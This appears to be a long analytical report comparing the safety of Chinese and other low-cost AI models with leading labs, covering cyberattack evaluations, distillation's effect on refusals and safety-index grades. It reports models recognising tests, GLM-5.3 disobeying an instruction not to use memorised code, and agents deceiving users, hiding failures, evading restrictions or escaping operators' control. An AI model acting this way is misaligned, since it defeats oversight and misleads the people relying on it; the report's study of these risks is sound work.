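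GLM-5.3 and Mythos are so close in ability that their safeguards determine which is more useful to an attacker. By the calculation used for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 would be the better tool if Mythos's safeguards stopped as few as one attempt in seven.

Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai, so results from other testers are valuable. Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. AsiaOne reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test, though the scenarios were not identical. Irregular's results support Anthropic's finding that the safeguards are weak, but they suggest a larger gap in ability than 12% against 14%.

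Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly concluded that GLM-5.3 was worse than its predecessor at writing attack code. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news article, the institute ran the model on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, each worth up to 16 points. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, far below its predecessor's 2.80. The testers found in the records that the model had never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the tasks. They changed three settings in the software that passes tasks and results to the model and ran both GLM models again.

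| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Tasks at the most serious level (out of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

The score rose almost fourteenfold, although the model had not changed. A regulator who saw only the first run would have thought GLM-5.3 nearly harmless. The corrected score is close to the 8.70 that Z.ai published and to the score of about 9.8 that CAISI found by counting the best of three attempts. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less certain, because the institute reran only the GLM models with the new settings.

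日本時事新聞 explains that the tests target one component of the Chrome browser in isolation. A real browser has further defences, which a high-scoring model may not be able to break through.

### What Chinese evaluators found

CAISI belongs to a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. Even if the testers measure honestly, politics can affect which results the public sees and when.

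There are signs that low-cost followers' models do worse in independent safety tests. CAISI reported GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking and jailbreaking along with the bad ones, and Britain co-signed the assessment of Kimi K3. The best check on these findings is whether evaluators in China find the same weaknesses, since they have little reason to exaggerate them.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in 2025. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI, reports that CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite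 code for malicious purposes. They refused less than 40% of the time when faced with advanced prompt attacks.

CAICT's findings support the central American finding that many of these models have weak safeguards. CAICT didn't test any American models, so its results don't show whether those would have done better. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists nine Alibaba models among the 15 tested, along with four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. Alibaba is much richer than the other two developers, so comparing their results could have shown whether money makes a difference. But CAICT published most of the results without the models' names, so we can't tell whether Alibaba's did better.

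Evaluators in the two countries also look for different things. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, CAICT reported that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Both sides check political content but object to different material. CAISI faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives. According to ChinAI, CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on "sensitive categories" and called this a new kind of content security risk. Neither result shows whether a model would help someone carry out an attack.

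Concordia AI, a Chinese evaluator, compares Chinese and American models in its own risk monitor. The monitor covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in four areas: hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control (AI acting outside its operators' control). In its figures for the third quarter of 2025, only the models of two leading laboratories, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaking, across 31 methods.

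The differences among the other developers don't match their budgets. Risk in hacking, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models alike, although Alibaba has far more money than the other two. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, as did biological risk for the Hunyuan models of the Chinese technology giant Tencent, though neither company is poor. Open-weight models were about as safe as proprietary ones, except in biology, where they did notably worse. If a tight budget were the main cause of weak safeguards, we would expect Alibaba, xAI and Tencent to do better than the poorer developers, and in these figures they don't.

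For the first quarter of 2026, AI Safety in China reports that safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. After Concordia launched version 2.0 of the monitor in July 2026, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These indices rise when models become more capable as well as when safeguards weaken, so they can rise even while refusals improve. Some of the increase may also come from changes in method between the two versions.

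### With and without the provider's filters

A developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests and can also run separate filters on its own servers. People who download the model get the trained refusals but not the filters.

In its tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI ran the American models with the filters their customers get. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, without adding any filters, and warned that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. Testing the weights without filters is a reasonable way to measure risk, because an attacker can download them too, but it is a poor way to measure how much safety work a developer has done. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and a test of the weights alone would miss both.

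Measuring how much the filters contribute requires testing the same model with and without them. DeepSeek did this in the safety report that accompanied its 2025 article on R1 in the journal *Nature*. Its external risk control checks users' messages against a list of risky terms and has another model review suspicious conversations. R1 came close to rival models on safety benchmarks with the risk control on, but did worse with it off.

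A company's favourable report on its own product is weak evidence, but DeepSeek had no reason to invent a weakness. Its finding that R1 is less safe without filters is more believable than its finding that R1 with filters is nearly as safe as its rivals. A business that uses DeepSeek's own service may therefore get much better protection than the 94% figure suggests, while one that runs the downloaded model gets little beyond the trained refusals unless it adds its own filters.

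Missing filters probably don't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also open-weight, and CAISI listed it among the American models in the 2025 comparison. If the 8% is an average across all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of requests, even if the other three refused everything. That would still be far below DeepSeek's 94%, and the difference would have to come mostly from how the developers trained their models. One possible reason is that distillation doesn't preserve safety training.

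### Models that recognise or remember tests

These comparisons all assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell test conversations from real ones in a set of 1,000 records. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those models are now well over a year old, and current ones may be better at telling the two apart.

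A model that recognises a safety test may behave more carefully than it would with a real user, which makes it look safer than it is. If the leaders' models recognise tests more often because they are more capable, the tests exaggerate their advantage over the followers.

The ten ExploitBench tasks that GLM-5.2 didn't refuse may also overstate how likely it is to help a criminal. The benchmark is public and uses known flaws, so a model that recognises it could reasonably treat the tasks as an exercise and help. But a criminal's request may look much the same to the model, and a safeguard that can't tell the two apart gives little protection.

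Models can also memorise the material in a test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment in which Irregular added flaws to open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code memorised from training contributed to the result. Sometimes it provided the first clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already reached. GLM-5.3 may therefore be less able to find flaws in unfamiliar programs than its score suggests. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it is not clear that memorisation favours the followers.

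In a separate test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, and used the code to reach correct answers. This failure matters to any company that gives an agent access to its systems and expects it to stay within limits, but a test that counts only refusals or correct answers would miss it.

Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions, according to AsiaOne. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had independently escaped its operators' control, as agents at American companies had. The leaders' advantage in refusing harmful requests may therefore not extend to keeping agents under control. The American incidents don't prove that Chinese agents are safer, though, because a more capable agent has more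 ways to escape and a company that watches its agents closely will discover more of what they do.

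## Does copying a model's abilities also copy its safety?

Some followers train their models partly on answers from leaders' models, and weak safeguards could be a side effect of this training. A follower might then release an unsafe model without deciding to spend less on safety. But if the safeguards are cheap to fix, a tight budget is a poor reason not to fix them.

### How distillation works

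Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 to make smaller versions of large models, and leading companies still use it on their own products. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, said the word is now often used more loosely. In this sense, a developer asks one model (the teacher) for answers and uses them to train another (the student).

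Suppose a follower wants to copy a competitor's coding skill. It writes many coding prompts, sends them to the competitor's model (the teacher) through a paid API, and saves the replies. It throws out the bad replies and pairs the rest with their prompts. Then it fine-tunes the student, an existing model, by continuing its training on these pairs. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer *y*, the training reduces −log *q*(*y*|*x*), where *q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the student gives that answer. This quantity is zero when the student is certain to give the teacher's answer, and it grows as that answer becomes less likely.

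A company that owns both models can train the student to match the probability the teacher gives each possible next word, as well as the words the teacher chose. A company copying a competitor's model often can't do this, because the competitor's service returns only the text.

Toner notes that distillation can't reproduce a whole model, though it lets a follower speed up or skip some stages of training. A follower can easily copy abilities without copying safety. Coding prompts are mostly harmless, so the teacher's saved replies contain few refusals, and a follower that wants coding skill would probably discard those. The teacher's filters are separate programs, and the student can't learn them from the answers that pass through.

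The student model may also lose its own safety training. Fine-tuning changes the weights that make it refuse harmful requests, even when the new training data has nothing to do with harm. Most of the experiments measure this second kind of loss because they start with students that already refuse such requests.

### Harmless lessons can weaken refusals

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three small models on about 15,000 harmless instructions. Each small model (the student) learned from the full output probabilities of a larger model in the same family (the teacher). The researchers used both a chat format, which includes markers showing where each speaker's turn begins, and a plain format, which leaves them out. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded for each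 student, on the test where its safety worsened most.

| Student | Test | Before | After, plain format | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The damage was smaller on two other sets of harmful instructions, where no student complied with more than 11% after distillation. The students also gained more ability from the chat format. Llama's average score on ordinary tasks rose from 19.8 to 29.0 with it and to 24.8 without it. A follower that cares about ability would therefore choose the chat format, even though it damages safety more.

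Budathoki and colleagues also fine-tuned the students on the same instructions without a teacher. On SORRY-Bench, in the chat format, this weakened safety about as much as distillation did. Harmful requests succeeded 53.2% of the time with Gemma, compared with 51.4% after distillation, and the results for Llama and Qwen were also close. On HarmBench, though, distillation was clearly worse for Llama and Gemma. So part of the loss comes from any further training on harmless material, and a follower that trained only on material it wrote itself would face some of the same problem.

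Distillation doesn't damage every kind of good behaviour equally. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Developers had turned them into reasoning models through fine-tuning on worked solutions, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), or distillation from a stronger reasoning model.

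| Measure | Ordinary models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score under neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Leaked private data when shown examples of leaking | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Gave stereotyped answers under neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Refused harmless ethical questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Withstood harmful requests | 80% | 20% |

Distillation affected toxicity the least of the three methods. Toxicity rose to 41.9% after fine-tuning on worked solutions and to 31.4% after reinforcement learning. Distillation also reduced leaks. But the distilled models became much worse at telling when to refuse, which a buyer who checked only for offensive language would have missed. They refused a third of the harmless ethical questions, yet most attempts to get harmful answers succeeded.

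### Teaching safety can backfire

A follower could try to copy the teacher's safety deliberately by asking it harmful questions and training the student on its refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, using about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They trained three smaller models only on the text of answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, as a competitor would, then tested them on 3,150 other prompts.

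Gemma, Qwen and Llama all complied with more harmful requests than before. Gemma's rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama's rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, but repeated runs showed that this difference could be due to chance. The teacher complied with only 3.1%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to borderline answers from the teacher, o1-mini, which discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. Another model classified about a third of o1-mini's replies this way. A small student may learn from them to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where to stop. When the researchers trained only on simple refusals, the rates fell to 5.9% for Llama and 4.0% for Qwen, both below their original rates. Gemma's was 12.0%, still above its original 5.0%. The cleaned data set was also much smaller, so less training may account for some of the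 improvement.

A more elaborate method, deliberative alignment, trains the student on reasons as well as refusals. The teacher reads a written safety policy, reasons about a request and answers it. The developer removes the policy, discards unsafe answers and trains the student on the remaining reasoning and answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested this with seven teachers and six students. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students.

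The students were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had first produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time. Inside the student, the unsafe answers looked more like the original model's, so the new training may not have fully replaced the old behavior. Choosing the answer least like the original model's cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, but it also lowered scores on general knowledge and mathematics by roughly a tenth, and generating eight answers for every request is expensive.

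Teaching safety to a student model sometimes works. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher so that it refused nearly every request, and reports that the students picked up its safety features without its habit of refusing harmless requests. In *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), students learned to judge when a question calls for treating demographic groups differently. Distillation made their judgments more accurate but their explanations more harmful, although the teacher had instructions to avoid harmful content. *DART* then compared explanations from before and after distillation, picked out those that had become worse and trained the student on safer ones. This removed 72.6% of the problem cases. The paper describes finding those cases among the test questions, so the figure may overstate how well the repair works on new questions.

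### What predicts the outcome

A teacher model's safety is a poor guide to its student's. Budathoki and colleagues used teachers with safety training, and the student models still became less safe. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier research showing that some characteristics can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. But if safe behaviour passed reliably in this way, harmless training data from a safe teacher should have protected the students in Budathoki's study.

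The choice of safety examples matters more. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, compared several sets of training data on the same student models. One set, SafeChain, contains reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1 that a safety filter had approved. Training Qwen3-4B on it raised the model's rate of harmful answers on one test from 8.3% to 41.2%. Another set, STAR-1, has just 1,000 examples, selected from a larger teacher's reasoning about safety policies. Training on it instead lowered the rate to 5.8%.

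The result also depends on the student model. Gemma's 2-billion-parameter model had the largest increase in both Budathoki's and Zhang's experiments. Lee and colleagues argue that a student learns best from examples close to what it would have written itself, so their method has the student write the examples. In the experiments where refusals improved, someone had deliberately built safety into the training. None of these students had more than 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 685 billion, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how severe the problem is in a follower's main product.

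### What Anthropic alleged

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese followers of distilling its Claude models without permission. Its report *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the firms used resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced each account Anthropic banned.

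A single prompt sent to copy a model looks like any customer's request. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because many accounts sent near-identical prompts on a few subjects, mainly coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. It traced them through internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

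None of the three firms had replied when TechInformed reported the allegations. US officials later made similar allegations. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that in September three American security agencies also named Alibaba, Z.ai and StepFun, another Chinese developer. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

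The evidence that copying happened is fairly strong. OpenAI and Google have reported attempts on their own models, and Toner, who has no product to sell, finds the overall evidence strong. It is less clear how much the followers gained, and Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. The evidence for particular accusations may also be weaker. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that when a White House official accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, researchers objected that there was no evidence.

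Anthropic also claims that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", but it offers much less evidence for this and reports no test of any model that the three firms trained on Claude's answers. Its reasoning is plausible, because training data on coding and tool use resembles the harmless data that weakened refusals in Budathoki's experiment. But a developer can add safety training after distillation. American agencies name Z.ai among the distillers, yet its GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests when the American government tested it. A direct test would compare a follower's model with an otherwise identical one trained without the copied answers, but only the follower could easily run that test.

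Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim, because customers who believe copies are unsafe have a reason to pay more for Claude. It also supports limits on chip exports to China, and argues that people who see the followers' progress as proof that the limits have failed are overlooking the copying.

Anthropic's account suggests that followers can copy a model's restraint when they want to. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects, which the Chinese government cares about.

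If the agencies are right about a company as rich as Alibaba, a follower doesn't have to be poor to distil.

### What a repair would cost

Lee and colleagues give the best evidence on the cost of making a student model safer. In their method, ThinkSafe, they tell the student that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then record its reasoning and refusal. They use a separate model to remove unsafe answers, then train the student on the rest without the hint, along with its own answers to harmless prompts. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this took about three hours on two Nvidia H100 chips and reduced the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 68% to 40%. The rate fell proportionally more for larger students, from 38% to 10% for Qwen3-4B and from 35% to 9% for Qwen3-8B.

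At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the smallest repair cost about $18. If the cost rises in proportion to parameter count, the same repair for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take about 7,000 chip-hours, or $21,000. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* gives R1's reported training cost as roughly $6 million, so the repair would add about 0.4% to that cost. This crude estimate leaves out staff, failed attempts and testing. Even if it is ten times too low, the computing would cost much less than the original training.

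The repair also works on distilled models. DeepSeek used R1 to teach a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which gave harmful answers to 52% of HarmBench's requests. Training on STAR-1's 1,000 examples cut that to 21%, and ThinkSafe cut it to 27%. STAR-1 lowered the model's average reasoning score from 67.7% to 64.5% and made it refuse 12% of harmless prompts, up from 0.4%. A firm that competes on benchmark scores may care more about the three-point drop in reasoning than about the computing bill, but ThinkSafe left the reasoning score almost unchanged.

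A repaired model that still complies with a fifth of harmful requests is far from safe, because an attacker who tries a few different ones will get help. Lee and colleagues tested single prompts, not long conversations or agents, and they assumed that the student had already had some safety training. Their method doesn't add filters or monitoring, or test whether a model can help make a pathogen. A tight budget could explain why a follower spends too little on filters, monitoring and tests for such dangers, but it is a weak explanation for a model that complies with openly malicious requests.

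## Do low-cost followers do less safety work, and is low cost the reason?

Besides refusals, safety practice includes risk testing, safety frameworks and disclosure. Comparing companies on these is harder than testing their models, because outsiders can't see most of the work.

### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the three leading laboratories and six followers. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas.

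Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies. They used fixed standards, with grades from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points). The institute averaged the experts' grades within each of the six areas, then averaged the area grades.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
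|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
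| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

"Current harms" covers results on safety benchmarks, real incidents, privacy and military work. "Existential safety" covers preparation for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control.

The followers do much less visible safety work than the leaders. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not. The leaders documented their tests for dangerous abilities, worked with outside testers and paid people who reported weaknesses. Reviewers found little or no such work to assess at the other four companies.

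The leaders' grades are poor too, with none above a C+ overall. No company ran controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none let independent experts review its own testing. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after OpenAI's staff had used the model widely.

There are reasons to be careful with these grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A few indicators come close to measuring agreement with the institute, since companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Reviewers also chose their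 own weights within each area, and not every reviewer graded every area, so a difference of 0.01, or even 0.2, probably means nothing.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in whatever controls they need. This objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a developer prevents customers from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, which is close to impossible once the weights are public. But a company that publishes weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had published neither. Z.ai and Alibaba also release weights and scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

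### 857 releases

SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, took a narrower approach and counted published test results. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, and nine of those had one by the day of launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

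*Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that another 16 models got their results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Of the nine sets of results ready at launch, four described how safely the model behaves, and only three covered its ability to help with hacking or biology. The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of those dangers.

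The 3.6% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. It counts minor variants the same as flagships, so a developer that tests its largest model thoroughly and then releases seven smaller versions may get credit for only one release in eight. It also includes releases from as far back as 2021, when no model could help an attacker much and missing tests mattered less. Neither objection applies much to reasoning models, which are newer and usually more capable, yet Antipov reports that 93% of those releases had no published results either.

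SemiAnalysis's count is good evidence that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. It is weak evidence of how far they trail other developers, because it covered only Chinese ones and there is no matching figure for American ones. Judging by the index, the three leading laboratories would do far better, since reviewers credited all of them with documented testing. But including every small or outdated American model in a count would lower the American percentage too.

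### Undisclosed or not done?

A company that publishes no safety test results may not have run any tests, or it may have kept the results private. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor safety practice, and SemiAnalysis says companies could have run tests privately.

Some low-cost followers clearly do safety work that they don't publish. Z.ai received an F for risk assessment, yet it must have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse openly malicious requests. According to ChinAI, CAICT works with an industry alliance to get developers to take part in its tests. It left the models' names out of most of its results, so some developers probably know more about their models' weaknesses than the public does. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a researcher who trains AI agents at one Chinese company told visitors that the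 team drew some of its ideas about safety from Western institutions such as METR, an American organisation that tests what models can do on their own. This is only one person's remark, but it suggests an interest in safety that wouldn't show up in published documents.

Z.ai's answers to the institute's survey give the best view of this hidden work. The institute asked about teams doing technical safety research, and distinguished between protecting current products and studying future dangers. Z.ai named a Safety Center with "10+" technical staff and described its job as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building filters. It listed no team for longer-term research. It said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but had not published it because the field was changing quickly.

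Z.ai's unpublished work seems to be mostly on safeguards, which is consistent with GLM-5.2's mixed test results. Z.ai is more likely not to have run tests for dangerous abilities at all. Publishing results takes little extra work once a developer has run a test, and a company with reassuring results would usually have a reason to release them. But missing results are weaker evidence that no tests were run if buyers don't reward good results, and a developer may also withhold results because they were bad.

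Staff numbers and budgets would settle much of this question, but the companies mostly keep them private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered the same survey question by naming their safety teams without saying how many people work in them. Ten people could be a large share of a small company's researchers or a token effort. Even less information is available about spending. The institute could not assess what any developer spends on protecting its model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a follower spends a smaller share of its budget on safety than a leader does, so the case for underinvestment has to rest on the companies' practices.

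Secret testing can prevent harm if it leads a company to hold back a dangerous model. But buyers and governments can't check it, and the followers fall short on disclosure no matter how much testing they do in private.

### Is money the reason?

If tight budgets were the main cause, rich followers would score about as well as the leaders. Nine companies are too few for a proper statistical analysis, but some are alike in most respects and differ in one, so comparing those is more useful.

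| Comparison | What they share | Main difference | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three leaders and Meta, xAI | American ownership, ample money | Being slightly behind | 2.32 and 0.99 |
| Alibaba and Z.ai | China, lag, open weights | Money | 0.87 and 0.88 |
| Chinese followers and other followers | Lag | Country | 0.74 and 0.77 |
| Meta and xAI | US, ample money, slight lag | Management | 1.32 and 0.65 |

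The leaders score 1.58 points more than the three Chinese followers and 1.33 points more than Meta and xAI, which could easily afford more safety work. A gap about 85% as large therefore exists even among well-funded companies in the same country. This percentage is fragile because it is based on only two companies. It would be 63% with Meta alone and over 100% with xAI alone, since xAI scores below the Chinese average.

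Alibaba and Z.ai are the best test of the cost explanation. Both work under the same government, trail the same leaders and release their model weights, but Alibaba is much richer. The reputation theory predicted that Alibaba would do more safety work, yet the two companies scored the same. Z.ai may have scored slightly higher because it answered the survey, but if money had a large effect, Alibaba should still have come out ahead.

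Money may have some effect among the followers as a whole. The three with ample money (Meta, Alibaba and xAI) average 0.95, and the three with less (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) average 0.56. But of the 20 possible groups of three from these six companies, three average at least 0.95, so chance alone would give the richer group a lead this large 15% of the time.

SemiAnalysis's count also suggests that lack of money isn't the obstacle to publishing results. It includes four technology giants (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu) and five start-ups. If money were the obstacle, the giants should publish more. The totals don't separate the two groups, but even if the giants made half of the 857 releases and published all 31 results, they would have published results for only about 7% of their models.

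Cost also does not easily explain which kinds of safety work the followers neglect. A lawyer can write a whistleblower protection policy in a few weeks, and publishing the standing instructions it gives its models costs a company nothing. Yet Z.ai and DeepSeek received an F for governance and Alibaba a D-, and none of the three got above a D for sharing information. They did best on current harms, where a good grade takes substantial work on training and safeguards. Z.ai and Alibaba earned a C- there, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and above Meta and xAI. A company short of money would probably produce the cheap documents and spend less on training.

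That result is partly due to what the area includes, since lawsuits over self-harm, sexual images generated by Grok, and military contracts all lowered the grades of Western companies, several of which have large consumer businesses. But reviewers also found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they expected. Plausibly, Chinese developers work on how their products behave, because customers and regulators notice that, and neglect documents that mostly interest foreign researchers.

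Money may still matter. No developer with a tight budget scored above 0.88, so ample money could be necessary for good safety practice, though not sufficient. Extensive testing of whether models help with weapons requires specialists and computing power, and Z.ai could probably not match Anthropic's programme even if it tried. But most followers are so far below that level that they could improve a good deal before reaching the limits of their budgets.

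### Country, openness, lag and management

Among the followers, nationality makes almost no difference to the overall score. One American, one Chinese and one European company failed, and the institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". A company's country may still affect which kinds of safety work it does. Antipov reports that Chinese regulation deals mainly with applications, content and the behaviour of AI agents, and doesn't require developers of the most capable models to test for dangerous abilities. Reviewers thought that the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly reflected this regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. They described leaving the most serious risks to government guidance as "complete passivity".

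Openness is a slightly better explanation. The four followers that release the weights of many of their models average 0.64, compared with 0.99 for Meta and xAI. Some indicators count against open models, as Mistral complained. But Z.ai and Alibaba both outscored xAI, whose Grok 4 is closed, and openness can't explain why a company has no whistleblower policy.

The scores divide most sharply between leaders and followers. All three leaders score higher than all six followers, which would happen only one time in 84 if the ranking were random. But the lag itself is an unlikely cause. Meta and xAI trail by only a few months, and it is hard to see how so short a delay would cut a company's safety score by more than half. Leaders also meet new dangers first, so they can't wait to see what goes wrong elsewhere, and governments and journalists examine their models most closely.

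The priorities of a company's managers probably also matter. Meta scored twice as high as xAI, although both are rich American companies slightly behind the frontier. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They also criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down and sometimes dismissing extreme risks. Anthropic, which scored highest, told the institute that it began as a safety research laboratory.

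Changes over time give some support to this explanation. Since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to November of that year, Meta has risen from a D to a D+ and xAI has fallen from a D to an F. Neither company's resources changed enough to account for that. However, the institute has since added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military work, and xAI did badly on incidents, so part of its fall may come from the new method. The explanation is also circular if our only evidence that managers don't care about safety is their company's weak safety practice. Public statements don't solve this problem, because the institute found that reassurances from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct.

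### DeepSeek's new policy

The index describes the companies as they were in June 2026, and at least one has since changed. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing its models' most serious risks. The policy, which ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes in detail, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek will compare a new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, and assign the new model to one of three tiers.

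| Tier | Ability in that risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
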